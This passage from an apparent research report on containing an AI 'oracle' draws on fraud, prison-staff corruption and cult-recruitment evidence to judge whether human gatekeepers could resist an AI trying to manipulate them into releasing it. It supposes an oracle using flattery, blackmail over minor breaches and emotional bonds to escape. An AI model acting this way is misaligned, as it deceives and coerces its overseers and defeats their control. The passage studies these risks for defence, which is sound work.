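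Expertise did protect people who used it to check facts that Madoff did not control. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm, tried to reproduce Madoff's returns and could not. He also calculated that the market had too few options, the contracts Madoff claimed to trade, for a strategy as large as his. The advisory firm Aksia told its clients to stay away after finding that a three-person office audited Madoff's multibillion-dollar business.

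The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had both training and warnings. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years, including several from Markopolos. SEC staff caught Madoff in contradictions, but they tried to settle whether he was lying by questioning him and never confirmed his trades with an independent party. The inspector general blamed this partly on inexperience, but a gatekeeper could easily make the same mistake.

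The Madoff case shows that many professional investors can fall for the same fraud, partly because each feels safer knowing that others have invested. We can't estimate from it how often experts fall for fraud, because nobody knows how many professionals looked at Madoff's returns and declined to invest.

### Lessons and telephone warnings

Burke and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on teaching people about fraud. In May 2019 they randomly divided 1,976 American adults into three groups. One group watched a three-minute video about the techniques of investment fraud, such as promises of huge returns and claims that time is short. Another read the same information, and the third got no lesson. Everyone then saw two fraudulent offers adapted from real ones and one legitimate offer, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in each.

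People who had no lesson rated their interest in the frauds at 5.4 on average and in the legitimate offer at 5.1, so they slightly preferred the frauds. A lesson lowered interest in the frauds by about 40%, to between 3.0 and 3.2, and lowered interest in the legitimate offer much less, to between 4.5 and 4.8. The lesson made people better at telling the offers apart as well as more suspicious in general.

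Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared. Half of those who took a lesson had received a second one after three months. Their interest in the frauds was still 9.5% lower than among people who had received no lesson. Burke and colleagues see this as evidence that reminders make the effect last. But this group had taken their latest lesson only three months earlier, while people who took a single lesson had taken it six months earlier. The protection may take more than three months to disappear, whether or not people repeat the lesson.

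The second lesson helped mainly people who already knew a fair amount about finance. It had no detectable effect among the least knowledgeable third. This is the best evidence for an expert gatekeeper, because it suggests that expertise helps people use a warning even if it doesn't protect them by itself. But nobody in the experiment could lose money, and people who have just watched a video about fraud can guess what the researchers hope to see.

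Scheibe and colleagues tested warnings on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. As Jensen and colleagues describe, volunteers phoned 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as past fraud victims. The volunteers warned some about one scam and others about another, and asked the rest about television. Two or four weeks later, a caller offered, for a fee of $279, to help them apply for a government grant. To accept, people only had to agree to receive a package containing information and a bill.

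According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, people were less likely to accept without hesitation if they had been warned about either the same scam or a different one. The same-scam warning also produced more flat refusals, but it worked only in calls made two weeks later, while the different-scam warning still had an effect after four weeks. The different-scam warning also increased the number of people who expressed doubts but accepted the package anyway. Such doubts would not protect a gatekeeper who still complied with the oracle.

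| Preparation | Time since the latest lesson or warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One short lesson on investment fraud | None | Interest in frauds about 40% lower |
| One short lesson | Six months | No detectable effect |
| Two short lessons, three months apart | Three months | Interest in frauds 9.5% lower |
| Phone warning about the same scam | Two weeks | Fewer unhesitating acceptances and more flat refusals |
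| Phone warning about the same scam | Four weeks | No effect |
| Phone warning about a different scam | Four weeks | Fewer unhesitating acceptances |

Oddly, the less relevant warning protected people for longer. People who heard about a different scam may have learned a more general lesson, or the difference may be chance. The protection still faded within weeks or months, as it seemed to among the university staff who received a leaflet about telephone scams.

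Protection may also be limited to the kind of message people practised on. *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* (Robb and Wendel, 2021) tested a four-and-a-half-minute training session about scammers who pose as the US Social Security Administration. The training helped people detect those scams, and scams impersonating Amazon, without making them distrust real messages. But training on one medium, such as email, did not carry over to letters or text messages, and its effect faded.

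### Warnings from banks

A bank can warn millions of customers at almost no cost, but the warning may do nothing. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a message through its online banking service to customers over 40. It said criminals were phoning people and posing as officials, and told customers to hang up if anyone asked for their login code.

Jensen and colleagues compared 247 customers who lost money to fraud in the six months before or after the message with a sample of 1,200 others. If the warning had worked, fraud among customers over 40 should have fallen relative to fraud among younger ones. Instead, the share of victims rose more sharply among the older customers after the message. An irrelevant warning is unlikely to explain this result, because about 60% of the cases involved the kind of phone call it described. However, the study may have missed a small benefit,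 and it doesn't show how many customers read the message.

An anti-fraud specialist at the bank pointed out another problem with such campaigns. When a bank tells its customers to distrust callers from the bank, it is also asking them to trust the bank's warning. An oracle's gatekeepers would not have this problem as long as their warnings came from people. But if they came to rely on the oracle's advice about which of its answers to check, they would be in much the same position as the bank's customers.

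Warnings at the moment of payment should work better, because customers see them just as they are about to lose money. *Mental States*, a study based partly on interviews with scam victims, suggests why these warnings sometimes fail. About 53% of the victims had seen a warning from the payment service before they paid, and 35% had skipped it. Some thought it was a routine notice that didn't concern them, or a software fault. About 12% asked the scammer what it meant.

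Judging by the percentages, the researchers probably interviewed only about 17 people. All of them were victims, so the interviews can't show how often the warnings stopped people. Still, the victims' explanations make sense. By the time they saw the warning, they had already accepted the scammer's story, so they looked for a reason the warning didn't apply.

A more specific warning can fail for the same reason. The British study describes a man who received notice that he had won a Spanish lottery and paid about £780 to release the prize. His sons and the Spanish embassy told him it was a known scam, and his sons showed him evidence. He then made two more payments, losing over £5,000 in all. A gatekeeper who had defended an oracle's answer to his colleagues for months might find it similarly hard to change his mind.

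Because warnings are unreliable, an advisory committee to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, called for more work on measures that customers never see, such as software that detects suspicious payments. These measures don't depend on anyone recognizing the deception, and neither does a limit on what a gatekeeper can approve.

### When forewarning produces resistance

Laboratory research shows more clearly when forewarning works. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn found that people who had been warned were generally harder to persuade once they heard the message. But before the message arrived, people who did not care much about the subject tended to move towards the view they expected to hear, perhaps so that nobody could later say they had been talked into it.

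A warning should therefore make a gatekeeper more resistant to releasing the oracle, but it may have little effect on how he reads the minor details of a long answer.

Forewarning also seems to depend on careful thought, as the title of *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* claims. Central route processing means judging a message by its arguments, while peripheral route processing means relying on shortcuts such as the speaker's status. A warning gives people a reason to look for weaknesses in an argument, but they need the time and ability to find them. An expert has that ability in his own field. If the oracle's argument goes beyond what he knows, he can only rely on shortcuts, and the most obvious one is to trust the oracle because it has usually been right.

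People may ignore a warning because they think it is meant for someone else. Psychologists call this the illusion of invulnerability. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* found that victims remembered being more confident than non-victims that nobody would scam them. It also cites a survey of victims of "It's Me" fraud, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, where 95.2% said they had not expected to be scammed. The survey is weaker evidence than the comparison with non-victims, because most people who are never scammed probably don't expect to be either.

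In experiments published in 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught students to distinguish advertisements featuring real experts from ones featuring people posing as experts. The lesson made the false experts less persuasive and the real ones more so. It worked best when the researchers first weakened students' belief that they were hard to fool, by showing them that a misleading advertisement had just fooled them. Telling students that they were vulnerable did much less.

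A lesson without that experience can leave people more confident but no more accurate. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action asked people to classify 12 messages as scams or genuine official messages, and gave some of them advice halfway through. Those who got the advice became more suspicious and more certain of their answers, but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. Only 2% of all participants classified every message correctly. People got about 70% of the messages right, and at that rate luck alone would produce a similar number of perfect scores, so there was no sign that a few people could reliably tell the difference.

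### What an expert, forewarned gatekeeper can expect

The available figures suggest that a warning would reduce a gatekeeper's risk of being fooled but not eliminate it. A fresh lesson cut people's stated interest in fraudulent investments by 40%. If it cut a gatekeeper's chance of accepting a false offer by the same proportion, an approach that would have fooled ten gatekeepers in 100 would still fool six. Three months after a second lesson, it would fool nine. A project could repeat the lesson every morning, which fraud campaigns can't do, so it might keep most of the initial benefit. But nobody has tested whether a daily warning keeps working or people start skipping it.

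A gatekeeper's protection should be strongest against requests that resemble ones he has already studied. If he has learned to recognise flattery, false urgency and appeals for secrecy, he has a fairly good chance of noticing them, especially if a colleague can check his judgement. His protection should be much weaker against anything new. According to the Office of Fair Trading study, people can learn to avoid familiar scams, but a creative new one is likely to do unusually well. Criminals mostly copy each other because inventing a scam takes effort, but an oracle could invent a new approach for every answer.

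Expertise should help most when the gatekeeper uses it for an independent check. A chemist could do this, as Markopolos did, by making a small amount of the proposed molecule and testing it. If the chemist only reads the oracle's explanation and finds it convincing, they are closer to the fund managers who worked out for themselves why the returns made sense.

Professional success is not a good basis for choosing gatekeepers either. The British researchers estimated that between 10% and 20% of people are especially vulnerable to scams, and noted that such people can have successful careers. When they sent out 10,000 imitation prize letters, people who said they had responded to a scam before were clearly more inclined to respond again, whichever version they received. Fewer than one in ten recipients returned a usable questionnaire, so the result is uncertain. But it suggests that a project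 would learn more from trying to fool its candidates than from reading their CVs, and failing the test would show candidates that they can be fooled.

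## Guarding people who manipulate: prison staff and inmates

Of all human jobs, a prison officer's is the most like a gatekeeper's. He has power over captives who may try to manipulate him. His employer warns him about them before he starts work, and he then sees the same captives every day, often for years. If holding manipulators captive and warning their guards were enough to prevent manipulation, officers would almost never give in to it.

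Prison officers are an imperfect match for an AI's gatekeepers. An officer can do most of his job without believing anything inmates tell him, but a gatekeeper has to use some of an oracle's answers. Inmates can also offer romance and money, which an oracle may not be able to offer.

### How inmates win over staff

Much of what researchers know about how inmates manipulate staff comes from inmates who succeeded. Worley, Marquart and Mullings (2003), in *Prison Guard Predators*, interviewed 32 inmates whom the authorities had investigated for inappropriate relationships with security officers. They found that inmates try very persistently to start such relationships, with differing motives. Cooke, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Professional Boundaries in Corrections*, summarise the three types of inmate identified in the 2003 study. "Heartbreakers" court a member of staff, and "hell-raisers"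 want to embarrass the prison. "Exploiters" look for a vulnerable employee, offer favours or presents, and later use blackmail, which is possible because accepting a present is against the rules.

Inmates who manipulate staff usually begin by choosing a target. Robert Worley's *Fishing for favors*, published in The Conversation, describes an inmate he calls Tommy, who looked for women who were unhappy in their relationships or had suffered domestic violence. Tommy acted friendly toward one kitchen supervisor and listened to her talk about her marriage. Cooke and colleagues describe research by Salter on inmates who had seduced several employees. These inmates pretended not to be interested in staff conversations while listening for mentions of money worries, family trouble or drug use.

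Next, the inmate offers or asks for a small favour. An inmate called Felix told Worley that he offered staff small gifts such as food. Some accepted and some didn't, but he was in no hurry, because "all I got is time". Other inmates ask the officer for something trivial, such as a pen and paper, or watch to see whether he overlooks a minor breach of the rules. They may ask for his advice and act impressed by what he knows. Some even stage a fight so they can protect him.

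The requests then grow. If the officer refuses one, the inmate reminds him that he has already broken the rules and could lose his job. The inmate can make this threat because exposure would do him little harm and might raise his status among other inmates.

By the time an inmate asks for drugs or a phone, the officer may therefore have a lot to lose by saying no. Drilling gatekeepers to refuse a short list of dangerous requests might not protect one who has already hidden several minor breaches. An oracle could threaten to reveal these breaches to the next panel member who reads its answers. A project could weaken this threat by letting gatekeepers admit small mistakes without losing their jobs, though some might then take the rules less seriously.

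These accounts explain how manipulation works, but not how often it succeeds. Everyone in the 2003 study had come to the attention of investigators, so the study left out inmates skilful enough never to get caught. Tommy's relationships with staff went undetected for about two years, until another inmate reported him. The study also left out inmates who tried and failed, who may be far more numerous. Inmates may also exaggerate their own cleverness. *Preventing Fatal Attractions* (Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen, 2010) also relied on interviews with 32 inmates. If these were the same people, it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings.

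Staff who spend the most time with inmates seem to be at greatest risk. Cooke and colleagues cite a 2009 US Department of Justice review of sexual misconduct in federal prisons, in which employees with the most inmate contact faced the most allegations. The rates per employee were highest in food services, recreation, and education or vocational training. A gatekeeper who works through problems with an oracle every day may be more like a workshop instructor than a watchtower guard.

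### The Clinton escape

Joyce Mitchell was a supervisor in the tailor shop at the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State. In June 2015 two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped with her help. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, spent the following year investigating how they did it.

Mitchell told investigators that Matt had flirted with her and "made me feel special". He then began asking for more favours. In the Inspector General's view, these requests showed that Mitchell would break prison rules for him and laid the foundation for the escape nine months later. Her relationship with Matt became sexual. She also wrote explicit notes to Sweat, who claimed he wrote back only to "placate her".

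Mitchell smuggled in hacksaw blades hidden in frozen hamburger meat, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016). She agreed to pick the men up outside the prison, but she never arrived and they fled on foot. After a three-week manhunt, a border agent shot Matt dead, and police shot and captured Sweat two days later. Mitchell received a sentence of up to seven years.

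Gene Palmer, a guard, got six months in jail. Prosecutors said he had accepted paintings from Matt in exchange for favours, including lending him pliers and a screwdriver to adjust an electrical outlet behind his cell. Palmer also carried meat into the prison for Mitchell without knowing that blades were hidden in it.

A conscientious gatekeeper should probably worry more about making Palmer's mistake than Mitchell's. Palmer doesn't seem to have wanted to free anyone, but he did small favours for an inmate and delivered a package for a colleague without checking its contents. A gatekeeper who forwarded an oracle's code because a colleague had already approved it would be making much the same mistake.

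The prison warned its staff about manipulation, but only briefly. Cooke and colleagues report that officers received 320 hours of instruction, including a 25-minute video called "Games Inmates Play". Civilian employees such as Mitchell received 40 hours, including a session on how inmates manipulate staff. The official review criticised this training as too shallow. Clinton is therefore evidence about brief warnings, not about the months of practice a project could give its gatekeepers.

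Mitchell and Palmer could not have freed the two men if their colleagues had done routine checks. WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* explains that officers at the front gate failed to screen employees, so Mitchell could bring in whatever she wanted. She also openly ignored her supervisors while she pursued the men. In March 2015, an officer searched Matt's cell of about 48 square feet and missed a hole in the wall about a foot and a half wide.

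Sweat spent 85 nights outside his cell, working on the route through the tunnels below. Guards on night rounds were supposed to look for skin and breathing or other movement in every bed. Some admitted falsifying the records. Newser's *Key to Inmates' Storied Escape* (2016) quotes one officer as telling investigators, "We got lazy," and reports that guards spent the time on books and crossword puzzles. The Inspector General found that the guards should have made more than 400 checks while Sweat was out of his cell, and that any one proper check would have foiled the escape.

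The guards had all fallen into the same habit, so adding more rounds would have achieved little. If the 400 checks had been independent, the chance of missing Sweat every time would have been less than 2%, even if guards did only one in 100 properly. The Associated Press reported that the guards' lapses were longstanding, which means that Matt and Sweat didn't have to manipulate most of the staff.

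Gatekeepers could easily develop a similar habit. If an oracle's answers were nearly always sound, checking them would soon feel as pointless as a nightly bed check on an inmate who had always been there.

### Two trained officers at Buckley Hall

HMP Buckley Hall, a prison in Rochdale in northern England, searched its staff, and on 28 March 2024 a drugs dog reacted to an officer named Jai Gascoyne as she arrived for work. She was wearing a necklace engraved with the letter D, and investigators found a card in her car addressed to Dil Nawaz, one of the prisoners. Investigators then learned from messages on her phone that another officer, Elle Walton, was in a relationship with his brother, Haq. In August 2026 a judge sentenced Gascoyne to 16 months in prison and Walton to 13 months, and each brother received an extra year.

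According to ROCU, a network of British police units that tackle organised crime, both officers had completed thorough training in security, corruption prevention and "conditioning", which means gradual manipulation by prisoners. Gascoyne had worked at the prison for more than two years and Walton for about one. Yet Gascoyne and Dil Nawaz spent over 159 hours on the phone to each other in less than seven weeks, or more than three hours a day.

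The police concluded that both women knew their behaviour was corrupt and went to great lengths to hide it, so ignorance of the rules can't explain what happened. In their messages, Gascoyne and Dil Nawaz talked of marrying, reasoning that the prison couldn't do anything about it and that she wasn't bringing in drugs. Fraud victims reason similarly when they see a warning and decide it is meant for someone else. An officer may know every sign of conditioning and still feel safe because she hasn't done the worst thing her training described.

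A second officer is normally a safeguard, but Gascoyne and Walton helped each other keep their secret.

It isn't clear how far the brothers were manipulating the officers. *Prison guards sent Moonpig cards to dangerous drug-dealing inmates* (Bardsley and Care, 2026) reports that the women received money from the brothers' associates, but that the relationships never became sexual and neither officer smuggled anything in for the brothers. The brothers may have been preparing to ask for more, or they may just have wanted girlfriends. The case also doesn't show that the training was useless, because Buckley Hall has about 200 staff and nobody knows how many of them the training has helped to resist manipulation.

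### How many officers get caught

National figures give a better idea of how often officers fail. *Prison Officers* (Richards, 2026), a written answer to Parliament on behalf of the Ministry of Justice, covers officers in bands 3 to 5, from ordinary prison officer to custodial manager. In the year to March 2025, the prison service in England and Wales completed investigations of 42 of these officers over alleged inappropriate relationships with prisoners or former prisoners. Disciplinary charges led to penalties for 23.

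The Ministry of Justice's *Additional data* (2026) lists 23,590 officers in these bands at the start of that year and 22,716 at the end. Of about 23,000 officers in post, the service investigated 1.8 in every 1,000 and penalised one in 1,000. The officer counts are full-time equivalents, so the rates per person would be slightly lower.

The disciplinary figure misses some proven cases. If an allegation may be criminal, the service passes it to the police. Convicted officers face immediate dismissal, but the disciplinary data do not record the type of misconduct behind these dismissals. In a separate answer, Richards reported that courts convicted 15 officers in 2025 of misconduct in public office involving a relationship with a prisoner. If none of them were among the 23 penalised, the combined rate would be about 1.7 in 1,000. Officers can also resign before their case ends.

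The figures leave out teachers, workshop staff and other civilians who might help a prisoner, so Mitchell would not have appeared in them. The largest gap, though, is probably the relationships that nobody discovers. Gascoyne was discovered because of a drugs dog, and Walton because of Gascoyne's phone. Nobody knows what share of relationships the service finds, but if it finds one in five, the true rate is five times the detected one.

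Press reports give a much higher number of investigations. Martin (2025), in *Surge in prison officers investigated over inappropriate relationships with inmates*, used a freedom of information request to show that investigations rose from 51 in 2020 to 144 in 2024. The ministry counted 40 in the year to March 2024 and 42 in the next, so the different reporting periods can't explain the gap. The press figure probably includes preliminary inquiries that never became disciplinary investigations, and perhaps other grades of staff, but neither source explains the difference.

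The two sets of figures are much closer on outcomes. Of the 144 people in the press figure, only 30 faced a sanction, including criminal charges, dismissals, transfers and formal warnings. The ministry's 23 disciplinary penalties and the six convictions in 2024 add up to 29. The match may be partly coincidence, since the periods and definitions differ, but both sources suggest that the service confirms roughly one case a year for every 1,000 officers.

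| What the figure counts | Officers | Rate per 1,000 officers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations in 2024, according to Martin | 144 | 6.3 |
| Sanctions in 2024, according to Martin | 30 | 1.3 |
| Completed investigations, year to March 2025 | 42 | 1.8 |
| Disciplinary penalties, year to March 2025 | 23 | 1.0 |
| Criminal convictions in 2025 | 15 | 0.7 |

The problem appears to have almost tripled in the press figures, but the ministry's count of investigations rose only from 40 in the year to March 2020 to 42 five years later. Penalties rose from 12 to 23 over the same period. The Prison Service says it is catching more of the people who break the rules, which would raise the number of penalties even if officers were behaving no worse.

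The low rate of one in 1,000 is some of the best evidence that gatekeepers could resist. A single message about vacation policy fooled nearly a third of the staff at the hospital in the phishing study, whereas officers face persistent manipulators all year and very few are caught giving in. Most of the relationships also stop well short of helping a prisoner escape. As at Buckley Hall, an officer can commit a crime without giving the prisoner anything he could use to get out.

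But the average includes many officers whom no skilled manipulator ever targeted, whereas every gatekeeper would deal with the oracle daily. If skilled inmates made a serious attempt on one officer in 50 each year, a yearly rate of one in 1,000 would mean that one in 20 of those targets gave in. A panel would also face the risk again every year it served.

### Inexperience and supervision

Many people who know British prisons blame inexperience. Martin quotes the chair of the Prison Governors' Association, who says constant recruitment leaves new staff with few experienced colleagues to guide them. In the year Martin wrote, almost 40% of officers had less than three years' service.

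Gallant (2026), in *The truth about sex behind bars*, makes a similar argument from his 16 years as a prisoner. He remembers older officers who noticed when a colleague's conversations with a prisoner went on too long. When managers saw the early signs in one officer who had become involved with a prisoner, they took her off the wing and, within hours, off the site. Gallant believes that staff cuts destroyed this protection. The Ministry of Justice counted about a quarter fewer officers in 2017 than in 2011.

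This explanation is plausible, but neither Martin nor Gallant compares the rates among new and experienced officers. HMPPS's *HM Prison and Probation Service workforce quarterly* (2026) shows that the share of officers with less than three years' service fell from 37.3% in June 2025 to 30.2% in June 2026. If inexperience is the main cause, cases should begin to fall too, unless the service gets better at finding them.

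In Gallant's account, experienced officers protected their colleagues as well as themselves. The officer whom managers marched off the site had not resisted the manipulation, but somebody else had noticed it. A project could do the same by having people who never talk to the oracle read its conversations with each gatekeeper and look for growing familiarity. They would need to look most closely at the conversations that seemed to be going well. Bronwen Frow-Jones, a Cardiff University researcher whom Martin interviewed, says that the prisoners with the most influence over the trade in drugs and phones tend to get on best with staff.

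### Abuse of power and bribery

Some of these cases may not involve manipulation by prisoners. An officer controls much of an inmate's life, and US federal law never accepts a prisoner's consent as a defence for staff, because their positions are so unequal. Cooke and colleagues cite a study that sorted employees who violated professional boundaries into those who felt sorry for an inmate, those who were naive, those who were in love, and predators who manipulated the inmate for their own gain.

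Even with detailed evidence, it is often unclear who was using whom. LBC's *Prison officer who had inappropriate relationship with drug dealer* describes Jahvine Kwamba, who at 19, after about four months as an officer, was in charge of 64 prisoners at HMP Fosse Way. She contacted one of them, Roberts Sokolovs, 1,367 times. His mother and sister together sent her £6,160, and she sent £660 back to the sister. Her lawyer blamed naivety and immaturity. The number of contacts suggests that she pursued Sokolovs. The payments look more like bribery, though the prosecutor found no obvious pattern in them.

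Bribery was much clearer at a jail in Baltimore, where a gang led by an inmate named Tavon White made about $16,000 a month from contraband. According to charging documents quoted by Cooke and colleagues, the gang bribed officers to bring in drugs and phones. An officer who smuggles for cash knows what he is doing, so he isn't being deceived. But money was not the only influence even there, because White had fathered children with four of the officers.

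Bribery still counts as social engineering, but abuse by staff does not. Removing the cases of abuse would lower the rate, but no one has published what share of British cases involve abuse. If half of the 23 penalised officers had abused prisoners, the rate for the others would be about 0.5 in 1,000. If the prison service also detects only one case in five, their true rate would be 2.5 in 1,000. Uncertainty about undetected cases therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about motives.

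The British case closest to a gatekeeper letting an AI out is that of Kerri Pegg, a former governor of HMP Kirkham. She approved temporary release for Anthony Saunderson, a drug-gang boss with whom she was in a relationship, and accepted a £12,000 Mercedes from him. She was jailed for nine years in May 2025. A new recruit in a relationship with Saunderson might have brought him a phone, but would not have had the authority to approve his release.

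## What cult recruitment shows about deep influence

Prison officers who smuggle for an inmate usually know that it is wrong, but a religious convert comes to believe that what he is doing is right. This deeper kind of change could leave a gatekeeper no longer wanting to refuse the AI.

Groups that critics call cults often ask recruits to give up careers, friends and old beliefs. The Unification Church is among the most studied of these groups. Sun Myung Moon founded it in Korea, and its members regarded him as the Messiah. In the 1970s, some of its young Western converts, popularly known as Moonies, gave up good prospects to sell flowers and hand out leaflets in the street. The press and anxious parents accused the church of brainwashing them.

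### From a first visit to lasting membership

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the accusation by tracking more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979, as she recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011). She reported the results in her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Barker writes in *In God's Name* that the church had near-complete control of the weekend. Guests had no contact with the outside world and few chances to talk to each other without a member present, and someone was likely to go with them even to the bathroom.

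Even so, 90% did not join, and most of those who did left within two years without anyone rescuing them. The Spectator's review of the book (1984) reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter got a very similar result from 104 potential converts in the United States. His *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) describes a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days, 71% of the guests dropped out, and 9% of the original group eventually joined.

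| Stage | Barker, London area | Galanter, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a two-day workshop | 100% | 100% |
| Chose to continue | – | 29% |
| Joined | 10% | 9% |
| Full-time members two years later | 4% | – |

Many more people dropped out before they ever reached a workshop. Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* quotes a summary of Barker's counts, which says that fewer than one in 200 people who ever visited a Moonie centre were still in the movement two years later. If nearly all the lasting members had attended a workshop, then fewer than one in eight visitors went on to one. None of these figures include people who took a leaflet in the street and threw it away.

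High turnover also kept the church small. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, estimated that 30,000 or more people may have passed through it in the West during the 1970s, but it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there.

Mercier uses low conversion rates like these to argue that even intense persuasion usually fails. But joining meant devoting one's whole life to the church. A gatekeeper can trust a false answer without giving up anything, so he might need much less persuading.

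Galanter's guests who continued after the first weekend but later dropped out accepted the church's beliefs about as much as those who joined. Judged by belief rather than membership, the workshops did about as well with 29% of the guests as with the 9% who joined, although some may have been sympathetic before they arrived.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Accusations of brainwashing became much more common after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them by drinking cyanide. The deaths are poor evidence of how many people Jones had persuaded, although they seemed to show that a leader could make people do anything. Barker notes that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, that the poisoning began with babies, and that several people died from gunshots while trying to escape.

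The American psychologist Margaret Singer made the best-known case that some groups brainwash people. In *The process of brainwashing*, she argues that they can do it without imprisonment or violence. A group keeps recruits unaware that it is trying to change them, controls their time and surroundings, and makes them feel powerless and dependent. It suppresses their old behaviour, rewards new behaviour, and teaches a system of ideas that allows no criticism.

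Singer gives the example of a young man at a lecture who took off his shoes because everyone else had, lowered his voice to match theirs and kept his questions to himself. Each adjustment seemed too small to matter. Yet he refused when the group invited him to another lecture. Philip Zimbardo, the psychologist who ran the Stanford prison experiment, likewise thought that cults use ordinary methods of social influence, but more intensively.

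Barker found that some people who attended the workshop did not join, and that some who joined left without help. This rules out the most extreme form of the idea, that the workshop alone determined the outcome. She later found that even among the first generation of children born into the church, the vast majority had left.

This refutes what many parents heard at the time from "deprogrammers", who sometimes charged tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap converts and hold them until they renounced their faith. It doesn't refute Singer, who accepted that the methods don't work on everyone or change people permanently. She claimed that many people give in, and that more do when a group organises its methods better. Her version is weak because almost any joining rate would fit it.

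Barker herself explained the conversions more by what the converts were already like. She compared them with guests who hadn't joined and with similar people who had nothing to do with the church. The converts were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and many were looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. She did not find them to be weak or highly suggestible.

But a group can also manipulate people who are already inclined to agree with it. Most people ignore a fraudulent investment offer, but that doesn't mean the few who send money made a free and informed choice. Attrition figures measure how often recruitment worked and how long its effect lasted, not whether the people who joined had weighed the decision for themselves. Barker thought neither complete control nor completely free choice was likely to explain why they joined.

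Each side also had reason to question the other's evidence. Barker pointed out that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on former members who had been through deprogramming, and who condemned their old groups much more harshly than people who had left on their own. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, adds that the theory suits almost everyone except the group, because it relieves the others of responsibility. Barker began her own study after a member of the church suggested it, and opponents called her an apologist for cults. But she obtained independent funding and insisted on a full list of British members so that she could select interviewees at random.

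Neither view gives a project an easy way to protect its gatekeepers. If Barker is right, the project should be wary of hiring idealists who want to solve the world's problems, but they may be the people most eager to work with an oracle. If Singer is right, gatekeepers have a large advantage, because the process she describes depends on people not knowing that anyone is trying to change them.

One anthropologist's experience suggests that this advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes a three-day workshop that Galanti attended under a false identity at a Moonie training camp in northern California. She was educated and on her guard against brainwashing. She didn't find any, but the members still influenced her through subtle social pressure, which she hadn't prepared for. One case can't show how often this happens, but a gatekeeper who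 had learned to watch for threats and flattery might be just as unprepared for ordinary friendliness.

### Friends, isolation and timing

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, explain why friendliness matters so much. They studied the Unification Church's first small group of American converts, whose identity they disguised. Lofland and Stark described conversion as a funnel with seven conditions, each of which left fewer possible recruits:

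1. The person had felt acutely frustrated for a long time.
2. He tended to see problems in religious terms.
3. He had begun searching for a new faith.
4. He met the group at a turning point, such as a move to a new town or a failure at university.
5. He became attached to at least one member.
6. He had no close ties outside the group, or none strong enough to hold him back.
7. He then spent time with members every day, which turned someone who merely agreed with them into someone who would give up everything.

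Converts often formed attachments before they believed. Lester, the most intellectual convert in the group, turned his life over to its missionary, Miss Lee, weeks before he could reconcile her teaching with his own reasoning. He explained that her answers to his questions were gradually closing the holes he had found in it. Lofland and Stark describe the final step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". An oracle would presumably be even better than Miss Lee at answering objections, and a gatekeeper who had grown fond of it might stop looking for more.

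Ties outside the group could lead people to leave it. A newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee, but his wife could not accept the group. He left in tears, still thinking its message was probably true, and took months to stop believing it. Similarly, Galanter found that the workshop guests who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who continued for a while and then dropped out, even though both believed in it equally.

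The seven conditions fitted every convert for whom Lofland and Stark had complete information, but there were only 15 such converts, and Lofland and Stark had built the model from the same group. McKinnon also points out in *The sociology of conversion narratives* that converts tell their life stories in the light of their new beliefs, so someone who thinks he has found the truth may remember his earlier life as a search for it. Breschel notes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* that Lofland later said he had not meant the model to apply to other movements.

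Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies from various groups and concluded that only two of the conditions seemed indispensable, emotional bonds with members and intensive contact with them. Even these may have exceptions, since Barker met a few Unificationists who had joined after reading the church's scripture, without attending a workshop. Text alone may therefore convert some people, though apparently not many.

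A gatekeeper's job would provide the intensive contact. It is less clear that he would bond with an oracle, but people may form bonds even when the other party does little. Barker's *In God's Name* describes a convert she calls Amy, who believed that her guru spoke to her in dreams, although he almost certainly didn't know she existed.

The project would have more control over the gatekeeper's ties to other people. If it housed gatekeepers in a remote compound to protect its secrets, it would separate them from the friends and relatives most likely to keep them from being won over. Sending them home every evening would be safer in this respect. The project could also give leave to any gatekeeper whose life had just been disrupted, since the converts Lofland and Stark studied had all joined at such a time.

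### Educated converts

Education did not reliably protect people from these groups. Barker became curious about the Unification Church partly because she met a member with a good history degree from Cambridge. The large share of middle-class converts doesn't show that education made people easier to recruit, because the church may have approached more students than factory workers.

In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist, had made sarin for the group, and Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, released some of it on a train. Both men knew enough to understand what the gas would do. Their training did not stop them from serving Aum, and it made them more useful to the group.

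We can't estimate from these cases how likely a scientist was to join, because nobody knows how many heard Aum's message and didn't join. Those who joined also weren't necessarily willing to kill. According to Barker, the vast majority of ordinary members didn't know their leaders were planning the attack.

Amy's story suggests why education may not protect people from cult recruitment. She was well educated and in her early twenties when she answered an advertisement for yoga classes. She liked the group that ran them because it also supported disaster relief and schools for orphans. She moved in, lost touch with her family and old friends, and later went to a remote training centre, where her trainer abused and exhausted her. She eventually went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking.

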